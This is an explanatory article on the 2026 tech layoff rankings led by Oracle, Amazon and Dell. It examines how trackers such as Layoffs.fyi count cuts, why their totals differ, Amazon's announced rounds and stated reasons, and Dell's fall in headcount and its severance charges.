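# Oracle, Amazon and Dell as the largest tech job cutters of 2026

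## The September 2026 ranking and how layoff trackers count

Oracle, Amazon and Dell are American technology companies that topped a 2026 ranking of job cuts in their industry. Oracle sells database software and cloud computing, Amazon runs an online store and a cloud business, and Dell makes computers and servers. The ranking comes from Layoffs.fyi, a layoff tracker. Layoff trackers are websites or firms that add up layoffs from news reports, company statements and official notices. All three companies were spending on artificial intelligence while they cut jobs, so people cited their cuts as evidence in the dispute over whether AI was already putting people out of work.

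The tracker's total for 2026 had reached 123,305 workers at 289 companies by September 2, according to Free Press Journal's *Tech Layoffs In 2026 Have Already Overtaken Last Year's Toll* (2026). That was already 699 more workers than in all of 2025, when the total was 122,606 at 278 companies. Oracle cut the most jobs, close to 21,000, followed by Amazon with 17,267, Dell with 11,000 and Meta with 10,400. Next were Microsoft, with roughly 4,800, and PayPal, Block and Cisco, with about 4,000 each.

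The top three account for 49,267 jobs, or 40% of the total, and the other 286 companies account for the rest. A mistake in one large entry can therefore shift the industry total. The three entries also rest on different kinds of evidence. Amazon's is based mainly on the company's announcements, Dell's on a fall in its workforce over a year that ended in January, and Oracle's on an annual report that followed months of leaks and estimates.

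### Layoffs, headcounts and notices

In a layoff, an employer ends a job for business reasons, which excludes resignations and dismissals for misconduct. Official US statistics use a broader category, "layoffs and discharges", which covers every termination by an employer, including temporary layoffs and dismissals for poor performance. USAFacts' *How many people are laid off in the each month?* (2026) reports 12.1 million of these from January through July 2026, 1.4% fewer than in the same months of 2025. The tracker's worldwide count of 123,305 technology workers equals about 1% of that US figure, so technology layoffs can easily rise in a year when total layoffs fall.

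Headcount is the number of employees a company reports on a given date. The difference between two headcounts is the net headcount change, which newspapers often report as "job cuts".

A hypothetical company starts the year with 1,000 employees. It lays off 40, another 85 resign or retire, and it hires 25. Its headcount falls by 100, to 900, but only 40 people were laid off. The other 85 departures are attrition, meaning resignations and retirements, which shrink a workforce if the company leaves the jobs empty. Selling a division would also lower the headcount, even though its staff would keep their jobs under a new owner. The change in headcount can also understate layoffs. If the company had hired 125 people instead of 25, its headcount would have stayed at 1,000 despite the 40 layoffs.

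Dell's figure of 11,000 in the ranking is the drop in its headcount over a year, from 108,000 to 97,000, according to company filings cited in CRN's *Dell Has Reduced Its Workforce By 27 Percent*. Dell made the reduction partly through attrition and reduced hiring, according to ChannelNews' *Dell Cuts Workforce Again As AI Pivot Accelerates*.

Companies report such figures by fiscal year, the twelve months their accounts cover, which may not match the calendar year. Dell's fiscal 2026 ended on January 30, 2026, so about eleven of its months fell in 2025. Oracle's ended on May 31, 2026, so seven of its months fell in 2025.

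A WARN notice is the warning of a large layoff that many US employers must give to workers and state authorities. The law applies to employers with 100 or more workers and requires 60 days' notice before a major layoff or site closure, according to Boing Boing's *Site tracks significant U.S. layoffs* (2026). One public dataset contains 41,894 notices filed since 1987, covering 5.3 million workers. The notices are good evidence because employers are legally required to file them, but they capture only part of the job losses in the United States and none abroad. That is a serious gap when counting cuts at a company like Oracle, which has a large staff in India.

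A WARN notice also does not always mean that jobs are permanently lost. Amazon filed one for around 600 jobs at a warehouse in Homestead, Florida, which it is converting to a different kind of distribution center. *Tech layoffs near 154,000 in 2026 amid AI restructuring* (Dayanand, 2026) reported that Amazon plans to reopen the site in 2028 and expects around 1,000 jobs to return.

### How Layoffs.fyi works

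Roger Lee, a San Francisco entrepreneur who co-founded a retirement plan provider, started Layoffs.fyi in March 2020, early in the pandemic, to help people who had lost their jobs find companies that were still hiring. He describes the site as a personal project. It now lists more than 4,400 layoffs at over 2,900 companies worldwide.

Lee lists a layoff only if the media reported it, the company announced it, or someone verified it in another way. Each entry links to its source. Lee puts accuracy ahead of completeness and leaves out rumors, so Layoffs.fyi describes its figures as a likely undercount. The site's home page, *Tech and Startup Layoff Tracker*, lists companies with the newest first and asks visitors to send in anything missing.

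The tracker undercounts job cuts when a company is missing from its database or listed without a number. Keenable's *Layoffs.fyi now counts 115,430 tech workers cut across 152 companies* (2026), a machine-made compilation that deserves some caution, gives an idea of the scale. Of 143 layoffs extracted from the tracker's company pages, 46 had only a percentage or no figure at all. Such entries seem to add a company to the count without adding any workers.

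Not every large entry is a minimum, though. Trackers can list a layoff based only on a press report, which may rest on an analyst's estimate, as it did for Oracle. When they record a net change in headcount as a layoff, they also count people who resigned or retired, as happened with Dell.

Lee's methodology note contains no rule for dating an entry, but the date appears to mark the news of a cut, regardless of when the workers left. A table in LatestLY's *Tech Layoffs* (2026), published on May 2, dates Oracle's entry March 31, Amazon's January 22, Dell's March 14 and Meta's April 17. LatestLY, an Indian news site, did not name the tracker in that article, but the numbers continue a series it had credited to Layoffs.fyi a month earlier. Dell's date is two days before the annual filing in which the company disclosed its new headcount. Meta's is in April, although Dayanand places the departure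 of those 8,000 people in May.

For most entries the difference is a matter of weeks, but for Dell it is close to a year. This affects the September 2 headline that 2026 had already overtaken 2025. The 2026 total was ahead by 699. Without Dell's 11,000 it would have been 112,305, more than 10,000 short of the 2025 total. Most of Dell's decline took place in 2025, so the headline depended on counting that decline in 2026, when Dell reported it.

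The methodology note doesn't mention corrections either, but Lee clearly makes them, even to past years. NerdWallet's *Meta to Cut 10% of Workforce in Latest AI-Driven Tech Layoffs* gave the tracker's 2025 total as 122,549 workers at 257 companies. By September 2 that total was 122,606 workers at 278 companies. The addition of 21 companies but only 57 workers fits the idea that many late additions come without a headcount. NerdWallet also gave the tracker's 2024 total, 152,922 workers at 551 companies. Even by this count, the 2026 total in September was still some way below that of 2024.

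Lee keeps a separate list of layoffs linked to AI, which he defines broadly. *AI Layoffs Tracker* includes layoffs that "the company or press attributed to AI", whether the aim was to fund AI investment, replace people or respond to a market that AI has disrupted. A company that dismisses staff to pay for data centers gets the same label as one that replaces them with software. By that definition, 33% of the layoff events tracked in 2026 were linked to AI, up from 1% in 2024, according to EconoTimes' *October Tech Layoff Plans and Cuts Top 5,000, NDTV Profit Tally Says* (2026). Lee cautioned that the largest of these cases did not establish that AI systems had taken over the dismissed workers' tasks.

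### How the ranking moved during 2026

FOX 13's *More tech layoffs* put the tracker's count at nearly 40,000 workers from 69 firms in mid-March. LatestLY's *Tech Layoffs 2026* (2026) reported 71,447 at 80 companies by April 7. Oracle's entry of nearly 30,000 accounts for almost the whole increase. Amazon followed with about 16,000 and Dell with about 11,000, and the order of the top three did not change afterwards.

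Other totals circulated on the same day. Telangana Today's *Oracle, Amazon, Dell lead global job cuts amid AI push* (2026) put worldwide cuts for the first quarter at over 61,000. The cuts at Oracle (30,000), Amazon (16,000), Dell (11,000) and the payments company Block (4,000) add up to exactly 61,000. The article also lists another 2,500 cuts at Epic Games and Salesforce, so the total looks like a quick sum of the best-known cases.

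By May 2 the figure was 92,272, and Oracle's 30,000 cuts now made up nearly a third of the total. LatestLY again put the number of companies at 80. That is hard to believe after an increase of more than 20,000 job cuts, and the number is probably left over from April.

Four months later Oracle's entry was close to 21,000, so it had changed by about 9,000 jobs between May 2 and September 2. The exact day is uncertain, but the new number suggests late June or after, because in late June Oracle disclosed that its workforce had shrunk by 21,000 people, or 13%, over twelve months. Blogshop's *The Running List* (2026), an aggregator, relayed the disclosure at the time. Nothing else in the public record would have given Lee a reason to pick that figure.

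The two numbers measure different things, so the later one isn't a correction of the earlier one. The 30,000 was an estimate of the layoffs Oracle carried out around the end of March. The 21,000 is the net change in headcount over a fiscal year that began in June 2025. It reflects resignations and new hires as well as layoffs, and it leaves out laid-off employees who were still on the payroll at the end of May. The later number is much better supported, since Oracle reported it to its regulator, but it isn't a count of layoffs.

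Lowering Oracle's entry from 30,000 to 21,000 also hides some of the year's growth. The tracker's total rose by about 31,000 between May 2 and September 2. Because Oracle's entry fell by 9,000, the additions elsewhere must have come to around 40,000. Meta's count rose from 8,000 to 10,400 and Amazon's from 16,000 to 17,267, and Microsoft's roughly 4,800 cuts were new in July. If Oracle's entry had stayed at 30,000, the September total would have been about 132,300, and the top three would have made up 44% of it.

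The September 2 list is the latest dated top five from Layoffs.fyi available in early December 2026. Keenable shows a lower total with the same date, 115,430 workers at 152 companies, supposedly from the tracker's home page. The most likely reason is that this total comes from an outdated copy of the page, since it includes so few companies.

Companies kept cutting in the autumn. Free Press Journal mentioned reports that Oracle was laying off around 3,000 people in India in September. In October Amazon confirmed cuts in two divisions without giving totals. Reuters, as relayed by EconoTimes, put them at fewer than 1,000 white-collar employees in one division and at most 250 in the other. Even if the cuts reached those limits, Amazon's total would be only about 18,500, well behind Oracle's. Dell's third place is much less secure. It led Meta by 600 jobs in September, so one modest round of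 layoffs at Meta would reverse their order.

### Why other trackers give other totals

Counts of technology layoffs in 2026 ranged from under 100,000 to almost 200,000. The highest came from the job search platform TrueUp, whose tracker showed 196,349 people affected on October 23. *Tech Layoffs 2026* (Gonzales, 2026) reported this figure and warned that it includes announced as well as completed reductions and is not limited to technical jobs.

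TradingPlatforms, a British firm that connects customers with brokers, published its own count. It rose from 80,117 in April, according to IT Edge News' *Cloud and SaaS Companies Account for 28,000 of April's 80,000 Tech Layoffs* (2026), to 163,427 in August, according to *Tech Layoffs 2026* by the news agency IANS (2026). Skillsyncer, a smaller tracker that includes only layoffs with a stated headcount, counted 100,443 in the first four months, according to Voronoi's *Tech Sector Has Cut 100,000 Jobs in 2026; Bigger Wave Still Coming* (2026).

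Two other counts cover the United States. Crunchbase, a business data company, estimated that at least 94,046 American technology workers lost their jobs from January through August. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counts the cuts that US-based employers announce. CFO Brew's *Tech layoffs are officially getting hard to count* (2026) gives the firm's total for the technology sector as 85,411 through April, and Abdullahi's *2026 Layoffs Tracker* (2026) gives it as above 123,000 through May.

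| Count | Period in 2026 | Total | Oracle's share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layoffs.fyi | to September 2 | 123,305 | about 21,000 | Technology companies worldwide; reported, announced or verified layoffs |
| TrueUp | to October 23 | 196,349 | 30,000 (as of May) | Technology companies; completed and announced cuts |
| TradingPlatforms | to early August | 163,427 | 25,254 | Worldwide; compiled from other trackers, news reports and WARN notices |
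| Skillsyncer | to end of April | 100,443 | 30,254 | Only layoffs with a stated headcount |
| Challenger | to end of May | above 123,000 | not given | Plans announced by US-based technology employers |
| Crunchbase | to end of August | at least 94,046 | not given | Technology workers in the United States |

The near match between Challenger's figure for May and Lee's for September is a coincidence. They cover different places and months, and Challenger counts planned cuts, which may take a long time to become layoffs. eBay and HubSpot, for example, both announced cuts in October 2026 and expect to complete most of them in the first quarter of 2027. Challenger's monthly figures also vary widely because they count plans. In *Challenger Report*, Blumenfeld (2026) reported 75,321 announced cuts across all industries for November, up 71% from October, with technology among the sectors where they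 were concentrated.

Definitions explain less of the gap between TrueUp and Layoffs.fyi, since both count announced cuts. Some of the 73,000 difference comes from the seven weeks between the dates of the two counts, and another 9,000 would come from Oracle if TrueUp still listed its cuts at 30,000. Most of the gap remains, probably because TrueUp includes many more companies and layoffs. TrueUp's count was also higher the year before, at about 246,000 layoffs, twice the Layoffs.fyi number.

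Because trackers count differently, they disagree on whether 2026 was a worse year for technology workers than 2025, though all of them show a bad year. By Lee's count, layoffs in 2026 had passed the 2025 total by the start of September. By TrueUp's, they were still about 50,000 short in late October, and at the average pace up to then they would reach roughly 242,000 by the end of the year, slightly below 2025. Crunchbase, which looked only at American workers, found 16.8% more layoffs from January through August than in the same months of 2025.

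The trackers are also less independent of each other than the table suggests. According to HR Dive (2026), TradingPlatforms draws its figures from several WARN databases, the news site TechCrunch, TrueUp and Layoffs.fyi. Dayanand compared the TradingPlatforms total for early July with a 2025 figure of 246,000, which is the same as TrueUp's. Two trackers that agree on a company may have taken the number from the same source.

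TradingPlatforms already listed Oracle at 25,254 job cuts in April, months before the annual report. Skillsyncer listed 30,254. The matching last three digits suggest that both trackers started from round press estimates, 25,000 and 30,000, and added the same 254 cuts from a more exact source, perhaps a WARN notice. Nearly all of each total is still an estimate, despite its apparent precision.

In early July TradingPlatforms raised the figure to 25,754. Dayanand explained that it included a round of about 600 employees in Romania, though the increase was only 500. Compare the Cloud's *AI Drove More Than Half of 2026's Tech Layoffs* (2026) gave the same figure later that month, but in August IANS gave 25,254 again. The firm never adopted the 21,000 that Oracle had by then reported. There was a case for keeping the older number, since a net headcount change can't disprove an estimate of layoffs,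 but the firm was still publishing a press estimate to the last digit well after Oracle had published its own figure.

Its breakdown by country also needs careful reading. HR Dive gives 121,072 cuts in the United States and 2,577 in India as of late June, but press reports in April said Oracle alone was cutting around 12,000 jobs in India. The simplest explanation is that TradingPlatforms counts each layoff in the country where the company is headquartered, which would make the American share look much larger than it was.

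Third place also depends on the counting rules. TradingPlatforms listed Cognizant, an IT services company with most of its staff in India, at 15,000, well above Dell's 11,000 and close behind Amazon. That figure is a maximum, because Cognizant planned to cut up to 15,000 roles under a cost program. Dayanand's account of the July figures lists Oracle, Amazon, Cognizant, Meta and Microsoft as the leaders and omits Dell, although 11,000 would have put it ahead of Meta. TradingPlatforms uses layoff announcements, WARN notices and independent reports. A drop in headcount reported in an annual filing is neither a layoff announcement nor a WARN notice. Cognizant ranks third if a tracker counts announced plans at their maximum, but Dell does if the tracker treats drops in headcount as layoffs and leaves out Cognizant's cuts until they happen.

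Amazon's layoff count varied the least of the three. It was about 16,000 in the spring. TradingPlatforms reported 16,600 in June and 17,094 in late July, and Lee reported 17,267 in September. The increase from 16,000 to 16,600 matches the number of layoffs in the WARN notice for the Florida warehouse. For Amazon, the trackers were adding small, documented batches to one large cut that the company had announced itself.

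## Amazon: cuts the company announced

On January 28, 2026, Amazon told its staff that it was cutting about 16,000 jobs, which is 93% of the 17,267 that Layoffs.fyi listed for the company in September. Amazon's entry is the best documented of the three because the company itself announced most of the cuts, although it left open what would happen to the people in those jobs.

### One layoff in two parts

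The January cut completed an earlier one. On October 28, 2025, Amazon's head of human resources, Beth Galetti, wrote to employees that the corporate workforce would shrink by about 14,000 jobs. Corporate employees are office staff, from software engineers to recruiters, and are far outnumbered by warehouse workers. In the same message, which Amazon put on its website, she wrote that the company expected to find more layers to remove in 2026.

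On January 22, Bloomberg's *Amazon Gears Up to Ax Thousands More Corporate Employees* (2026) reported that thousands more layoffs could begin the following week. People briefed on the plan told Bloomberg that managers had been free to make their cuts in October or wait until the new year. Galetti's second message, which Amazon (2026) posted six days later, fits that account. Galetti wrote that many teams had finished reorganizing in October, but others had not finished until January. Nickelsburg (2026), in *Amazon lays off 16,000 employees in major reduction of force*, called the January round the second part of a 30,000-person layoff, the largest in Amazon's history. Amazon had cut 27,000 jobs in 2023, according to Fortune (2025).

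LatestLY's table dates Amazon's entry January 22, before Amazon had announced anything. Judging by Bloomberg's report, this seems to be the date of the first press report.

Amazon announced its cuts in two parts, one on either side of New Year, so only the second counts toward 2026. Oracle's 21,000 is the fall in its headcount between June 2025 and May 2026. Amazon announced both parts, a total of 30,000 job cuts, within those same twelve months, so it would rank above Oracle over that period. The comparison is rough because Amazon's number is a plan and Oracle's is a net change in headcount. But Oracle leads the 2026 list partly because its entry includes seven months of 2025, while Amazon's entry covers only 2026.

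Many of the employees cut in the October round left in 2026. A notice covering 2,303 of them in Washington state, where Amazon has its headquarters, listed January 26, 2026 as the effective date.

Press reports routinely add 14,000 and 16,000 to get 30,000, which is a fair description of the scale but may combine a net figure with a gross one. In October Galetti wrote that Amazon would cut in some areas and hire in others, for "an overall reduction in our corporate workforce" of about 14,000. Read literally, that is a net figure, so more than 14,000 people could have lost their jobs. In January Galetti wrote only that the reductions would "impact approximately 16,000 roles", which reads as a count of the jobs cut, before any hiring.

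### How 16,000 became 17,267

Four smaller cuts add up to the other 1,267 jobs in the tracker's September figure. Three are listed in *Amazon*, US WARN layoff notices' compilation of state filings. The fourth was in Amazon's robotics unit.

| Date in 2026 | Cut | Jobs | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 28 | Company-wide announcement | about 16,000 | 16,000 |
| March 4 | Robotics unit | at least 100 | 16,100 |
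| April 17 | Homestead, Florida | 616 | 16,716 |
| July 2 | Seattle and Bellevue, Washington | 57 | 16,773 |
| July 16 | Port St. Lucie, Florida | 494 | 17,267 |

Lee has not confirmed this breakdown, so it is an inference, but an exact match from four separate numbers is unlikely to be chance. The TradingPlatforms count also supports the breakdown, since its figure for Amazon rose by 494, from 16,600 in June to 17,094 in late July.

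The robotics cut has the weakest evidence. LayoffCheck's *Amazon Layoffs*, a page of reported layoff rounds, lists it as 100 or more white-collar jobs on the team that designs robots and conveyor equipment for warehouses. The tracker appears to have entered 100 without marking it as a minimum.

The Homestead cut is real, but it was in a different part of the company. Amazon is converting a warehouse there that was due to close on July 2, less than two years after it opened. More than 300 of the workers had accepted transfers to other Amazon sites by April, according to WLRN's *Hundreds of South Florida Amazon workers will be laid off* (2026). About half of the 616 were therefore staying with the company, though the tracker's total seems to include them. The remaining workers have no promise of a job when the site reopens. Amazon plans to employ more people there later, but its notice described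 the separations as "expected to be permanent".

The two Florida notices account for 1,110 of the 1,267 added jobs. If the tracker includes Florida, it is hard to see why it leaves out similar closures elsewhere. In January Amazon (2026) notified Virginia that it would close five sites with about 691 employees in total. A facility in Buffalo, New York, was due to close on May 30, cutting 542 jobs, according to a Newsweek article carried by the Miami Herald. The Virginia and Buffalo closures total about 1,233 jobs, nearly as many as the tracker added. Newsweek also found notices for 4,865 Amazon workers in California, mostly because Amazon was closing its Fresh grocery stores.

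Some of these people may already be among the 16,000, since Galetti wrote of roles "across Amazon" and did not call the January cuts "corporate". But Nickelsburg and most other reporters described the 16,000 as corporate employees. If they are right, Amazon's entry omits several thousand store and warehouse workers, many more than the 300 or so transferred workers the tracker seems to have counted by mistake.

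### What the announcement leaves open

Galetti's announcement is good evidence of how many jobs Amazon intended to cut, because the company had decided on a number and had little reason to exaggerate it.

The 16,000 figure is weaker evidence of how many people ended up leaving. Amazon gave most US employees affected by the January round 90 days to look for another post inside the company. It offered severance pay and help finding work elsewhere to those who found nothing or chose not to look. Each person who found an internal post lowers the number of departures below 16,000, and Galetti could not know in January how many would. The experience at Homestead is a poor guide to that number, because moving warehouse workers to a similar warehouse is probably easier than placing thousands of office staff in a company that is cutting office jobs.

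The departures also came well after the January announcement. In Washington, they were scheduled from late April through late June, according to Dailyfly's *Nearly 2,200 Seattle-area jobs included in latest round of Amazon corporate layoffs*. Outside the United States, the timing depended on local law.

The 16,000 figure also doesn't measure how much smaller Amazon became, because Galetti wrote in both messages that the company would keep hiring in areas it considered strategic.

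### Where the US cuts fell

WARN notices provide some of the detail missing from Galetti's messages. In January, Amazon notified Washington state of 2,198 job losses, including more than 1,400 in Seattle and more than 600 in neighboring Bellevue. Axios' *Amazon cuts nearly 2,200 Washington jobs* (2026) counts these among the 16,000 job cuts. Washington's share of the total was about 14%, compared with about 16% in the October round.

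The compilation of US WARN layoff notices also lists eight January filings for Santa Clara County, California, covering 433 jobs. It lists another 240 jobs in New Jersey and 135 in New York City. With Washington's 2,198, that makes 3,006, less than a fifth of the announced total. Some of the remaining cuts were abroad, where the law doesn't apply, and some were in states or small offices that the compilation misses.

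It lists 2026 notices covering 4,695 workers but omits the closures in Virginia and Buffalo. WARN Firehose's *Amazon Layoffs & WARN Notices* counts 13,768 workers in 79 notices for the same year, and LayoffTracker's *Amazon layoffs in 2026* (2026) counts 15,757 in about 120. All three draw on official filings by the same employer. The lowest total is clearly incomplete, and the highest may include some notices twice, for instance where a state published an amended version.

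LayoffTracker's 15,757 and the announced 16,000 measure different things, so the first does not confirm the second. LayoffTracker counts only U.S. cuts, including those at grocery stores and warehouses, while Amazon's figure is worldwide and most reporters took it to mean office jobs. LayoffTracker places 7,020 of the workers it counts in California, where most of the cuts that Newsweek found came from store closures.

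The best evidence on which occupations Amazon cut comes from Washington state. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reported that more than half of the January cuts there were in core product and engineering roles. Later notices have a similar mix. *Amazon lays off 121 workers across corporate and fulfillment jobs* (Schlosser, 2026) described an August 31 notice that listed 49 jobs at a single Bellevue building. They ranged from entry-level software engineers and applied scientists to senior software managers and a vice president in the legal department.

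This doesn't prove that Amazon singled out engineers. It develops much of its software in Seattle and Bellevue, so even a cut spread evenly across the staff there would affect many engineers. The state's notices also aren't representative of the whole round, because most of the cuts were elsewhere.

### The cuts relative to Amazon's size

In October 2025 Amazon had about 1.56 million employees, including about 350,000 corporate employees, according to Fortune. The workforce shares below use these two numbers.

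| Cut | Jobs | Share of corporate workforce | Share of total workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | about 14,000 | 4.0% | 0.9% |
| January 2026 | about 16,000 | 4.6% | 1.0% |
| Both together | about 30,000 | 8.6% | 1.9% |
| Layoffs.fyi, 2026 to September 2 | 17,267 | not comparable | 1.1% |

The corporate percentages assume that all the announced jobs were corporate. A corporate percentage would not be meaningful for the tracker's total, because that total includes jobs at the Homestead warehouse. January's share would be slightly higher, at 4.8%, if all 14,000 jobs from the first round were already gone.

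Within three months, Amazon announced that it would cut about one in twelve of its corporate jobs, which is the relevant figure for its office workers. As a share of everyone it employs, Amazon cut far less than Dell or Oracle, and it ranks second among tech job cutters largely because it is so big. Dell's headcount fell by 10% over its fiscal year and Oracle's by 13%, and both figures include attrition.

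Much of Amazon's size also comes from the pandemic, when its workforce doubled as people shopped from home. The 30,000 corporate job cuts reversed only a small part of that growth, which was mostly in jobs outside its offices.

### Smaller rounds from July to December

Galetti anticipated in January that employees would ask whether Amazon now planned to announce broad reductions every few months. "That's not our plan", Galetti wrote, adding that individual teams would keep making adjustments. That was accurate up to early December, in that no later round came near the size of the first two, but the adjustments were frequent.

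In July Amazon cut jobs in its artificial general intelligence group, which works on advanced AI systems. Sunil (2026) reported in *Amazon to lay off employees in Artificial General Intelligence unit* that the company did not disclose how many. Trackers can't add a cut of unknown size to their totals, and the cuts in the breakdown above already account for the full total. The August 31 notice for 121 jobs in Washington came two days before the September ranking and doesn't seem to be included in it either.

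The next round came in early October and mainly affected the Stores division, which runs Amazon's main shopping website. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Amazon to cut nearly 1,000 white-collar jobs across stores division*, reported cuts in the United States, India and the United Kingdom. The headline's "nearly 1,000" overstates what was known, since the article itself gives only "fewer than 1,000". Bishop (2026), in *Amazon confirms job cuts impacting hundreds of employees in retail unit*, reported hundreds of cuts. They affected customer service, support for outside sellers and retail engineering, and came during one of Amazon's big sales events.

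Amazon gave notice of 95 job cuts in Washington state at the start of November. According to Bishop (2026), in *Filing*, an Amazon spokesperson confirmed that these jobs were part of the October cuts, not a new round. A tracker that added the 95 to its October figure would count them twice. The notice covered software engineers, product managers and support staff in the retail business, along with managers at several warehouses, according to The Daily Chronicle's *More Amazon layoffs in Washington state, as 95 workers are cut* (2026). Sixty-seven of the jobs were in Seattle offices.

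Amazon had meanwhile begun a second October round of job cuts, which Miller (2026) reported on October 29 in *Amazon reportedly cutting hundreds more jobs*. This is probably the round that Reuters put at no more than 250 people.

The latest cuts came on December 1, during Amazon's annual cloud conference in Las Vegas. Betz (2026), in *Amazon cuts white-collar jobs across Kindle, books and HR units*, reported that they affected fewer than 1,000 people, including some in Amazon Business, which sells to companies. Amazon would not give an exact count but told a local television station that it was a "relatively small number of roles", according to KIRO 7's *Amazon lays off hundreds of corporate employees* (2026). GeekWire estimated a few hundred, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Confirms Corporate Job Cuts During AWS re:Invent* (2026).

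Adding the August notice and the highest reported figure for each autumn round to 17,267 gives about 19,600. The real total is probably lower, since "fewer than 1,000" may well mean 400, although the undisclosed cuts in the AI group would raise it a little. Even with 19,600 cuts, Amazon would be below Oracle's 21,000 and far above Dell's 11,000, so it seems likely to remain second.

### Amazon's reasons

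The company's explanations changed between June 2025 and January 2026, mainly in what they said about AI. On June 17, 2025, four months before the October round, chief executive Andy Jassy wrote to employees about generative AI in a message that Amazon published. Amazon had built or was building more than 1,000 generative AI services and applications. As they spread, Jassy wrote, the company would need fewer people in some existing jobs and more in others. He said the net effect was hard to predict, but he expected that over the next few years efficiency gains would "reduce our total corporate workforce."

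Jassy was making a forecast, and he gave a reason for it. In remarks that Fortune (2025) reported two weeks later, he said AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, were already doing some of Amazon's coding, analysis and research. This is a version of the replacement explanation for job cuts, in which jobs go because AI does the work or lets fewer people do it.

When Amazon announced the cuts in October, Galetti first wrote that the company wanted less bureaucracy, fewer layers and more "ownership", its term for employees having responsibility for their own decisions. It also wanted to shift resources to its "biggest bets". She mentioned AI only later, when explaining why a company that was doing well would cut jobs. She called it the most transformative technology since the internet and wrote that it let companies innovate much faster, so Amazon had to be leaner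 to keep up. She presented AI as a source of competitive pressure and did not write that it had taken over anyone's work.

Within days, Fortune reported Jassy as saying that the reason for the 14,000 layoffs was "culture", not cutting costs or AI taking jobs.

In January, Galetti no longer mentioned AI when explaining the cuts. She again cited the need for fewer layers, more ownership and less bureaucracy, and said the world was "changing faster than ever". Nickelsburg reported that the company also said it had hired too many people during the pandemic, a reason Galetti had not given in either message. For the December round, spokesperson Brad Glasser said only that Amazon believed the new structure would help it deliver on its priorities. EconoTimes noted that Amazon had not attributed those cuts directly to AI.

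Galetti mentioned layers and bureaucracy in both messages, which is consistent with Jassy's comments about culture. Over-hiring could also explain the extra layers, since a company that doubles its workforce in a few years is likely to end up with more managers than it needs.

In June, Jassy said he expected AI to shrink Amazon's corporate workforce, but in the autumn he denied that AI was behind the company's biggest layoff since 2023. These statements can both be true. The forecast was for "the next few years", and four months is a short time for new software to make 14,000 jobs unnecessary, so the cuts may have come before the savings he expected. Amazon could also have cut jobs in expectation of those savings, which would make AI a cause even though it had not yet replaced anyone. Neither Jassy's denial nor Galetti's messages rule that out.

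The denial about costs is harder to reconcile with Galetti's October message. Moving resources to the biggest bets means spending less on other things, including salaries in Amazon's case. This comes close to the funding explanation, in which companies cut jobs to free money for AI data centers and equipment. Experts whom Nickelsburg cited favored that explanation for Amazon and its competitors, and Amazon's capital expenditure was rising. But Galetti did not name data centers among the bets.

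The jobs cut also raise doubts about the explanation that Amazon was removing layers of management. Removing layers should mainly affect managers, yet more than half of the January cuts in Washington were in product and engineering roles. Some of those people probably managed engineers, but some notices list entry-level software engineers, who had nobody to manage. Jassy said AI agents were already writing code, which makes replacement by AI a more plausible explanation for these cuts than Amazon's later statements suggest. It can't be confirmed without knowing who does the work now.

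## Dell: a fall in headcount over a year that ended in January 2026

Dell Technologies' *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report it filed on March 16, gives a workforce of about 97,000 on January 30, 2026. Dell had reported roughly 108,000 a year earlier. The 11,000 figure is the difference between these two headcounts, and Dell never announced that it would lay off that many people.

Dell appears to round its headcounts to the nearest thousand, so the true fall could be from about 10,000 to 12,000. Dell led Meta by only 600 job cuts in September, so rounding alone could have put Dell in third place.

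Reuters reported the fall as a decline in Dell's total workforce and took it as a sign that the company was limiting outside hiring. Other outlets called it a layoff. FOX 10 Phoenix, a local television station, used the headline "More tech layoffs", although its article said Dell had not broken down how many people it had laid off and how many open positions it had eliminated.

### What the 11,000 contains

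Eliminating an open position doesn't lower headcount, because nobody holds the job. Headcount fell earlier, when the last person in that job left and Dell didn't hire a replacement. Some of the 11,000 are departures of this kind.

Some of the fall also came from Dell's sale of its cybersecurity subsidiary, Secureworks, on February 3, 2025, three days into the fiscal year. Dell's reports cover its subsidiaries, so the 108,000 presumably included Secureworks employees and the 97,000 did not. Dell did not mention the sale when it explained the fall in headcount.

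Only the last 30 of the fiscal year's 364 days fell in 2026. If the workforce shrank at an even pace, about 900 of the 11,000 jobs were lost in 2026, which would not put Dell near the top of the list of that year's largest job cutters.

Some of the layoffs in that period were reported at the time. *戴尔科技*, the page of Dell stories on the Chinese technology site DoNews, carried an item on September 9, 2025, about job cuts in Shanghai and Xiamen. The cuts affected the storage business and the PC division, and were Dell's third round in China in about three months.

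This was also Dell's third such annual fall in a row. Reuters reported the previous one, from about 120,000 employees to 108,000, in *Dell's workforce drops 10% in fiscal 2025*, and CRN traced the falls back to fiscal 2023.

| Fiscal year | Headcount at year end | Fall over the year | Severance charges | Charges divided by fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 133,000 | – | – | – |
| 2024 | about 120,000 | 13,000 (9.8%) | $648 million | $49,800 |
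| 2025 | about 108,000 | 12,000 (10.0%) | $693 million | $57,800 |
| 2026 | about 97,000 | 11,000 (10.2%) | $569 million | $51,700 |

Dell's workforce shrank by 36,000 people, or 27%, over three years. That is more than the 30,000 corporate jobs that Amazon, a far larger employer, cut in its largest layoff ever. People Matters, a human resources publication, noted that Dell's reductions unfolded over several years without one large announcement, which is probably why they drew less attention.

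Dell has specified the size of a job cut before. In fiscal 2023, according to CRN, it disclosed measures to reduce its workforce by 5%, which would be about 6,650 people. Its headcount fell by about twice that the following year.

### What the severance costs can show

The last column of the table divides severance by the fall in headcount, which assumes that the fall equals the number of people Dell laid off. The two can differ, because people who resign lower the headcount but normally get no severance, while people whom Dell laid off and replaced got severance without lowering the headcount. So although the column's range of $50,000 to $58,000 looks like a plausible payout per person, it doesn't show that Dell laid off nearly everyone who left.

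The average cost of a layoff is also unknown, and varies a lot between countries and employees. DoNews reported the terms of the September 2025 layoffs in China as "N+3", which usually means a month's pay for each year of service plus three more months, so someone with ten years at the company would get 13 months' pay. If the average across Dell was $100,000, the $569 million would cover about 5,700 people; at $50,000, it would cover about 11,400.

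Dell's severance charge for one year can include people who leave in the next, because Dell books the charge once it is probable that employees will be owed the money and it can estimate the amount. The $569 million is the charge, although Reuters and FOX 10 Phoenix both described it as payments. Dell's severance liability went down by $671 million that year through "cash paid and other", partly because Dell was still paying for cuts it had booked earlier.

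The charges rule out attrition alone as the cause of the decline. Even at $150,000 per person, which seems high for an average, $569 million would pay for about 3,800 layoffs. The upper limit is less certain. Dell was restricting outside hiring, so resignations, retirements and the departure of Secureworks staff probably outnumbered new hires, in which case Dell laid off fewer than 11,000 people. A figure between 4,000 and 11,000 seems likely, but Dell has published nothing that narrows the range.

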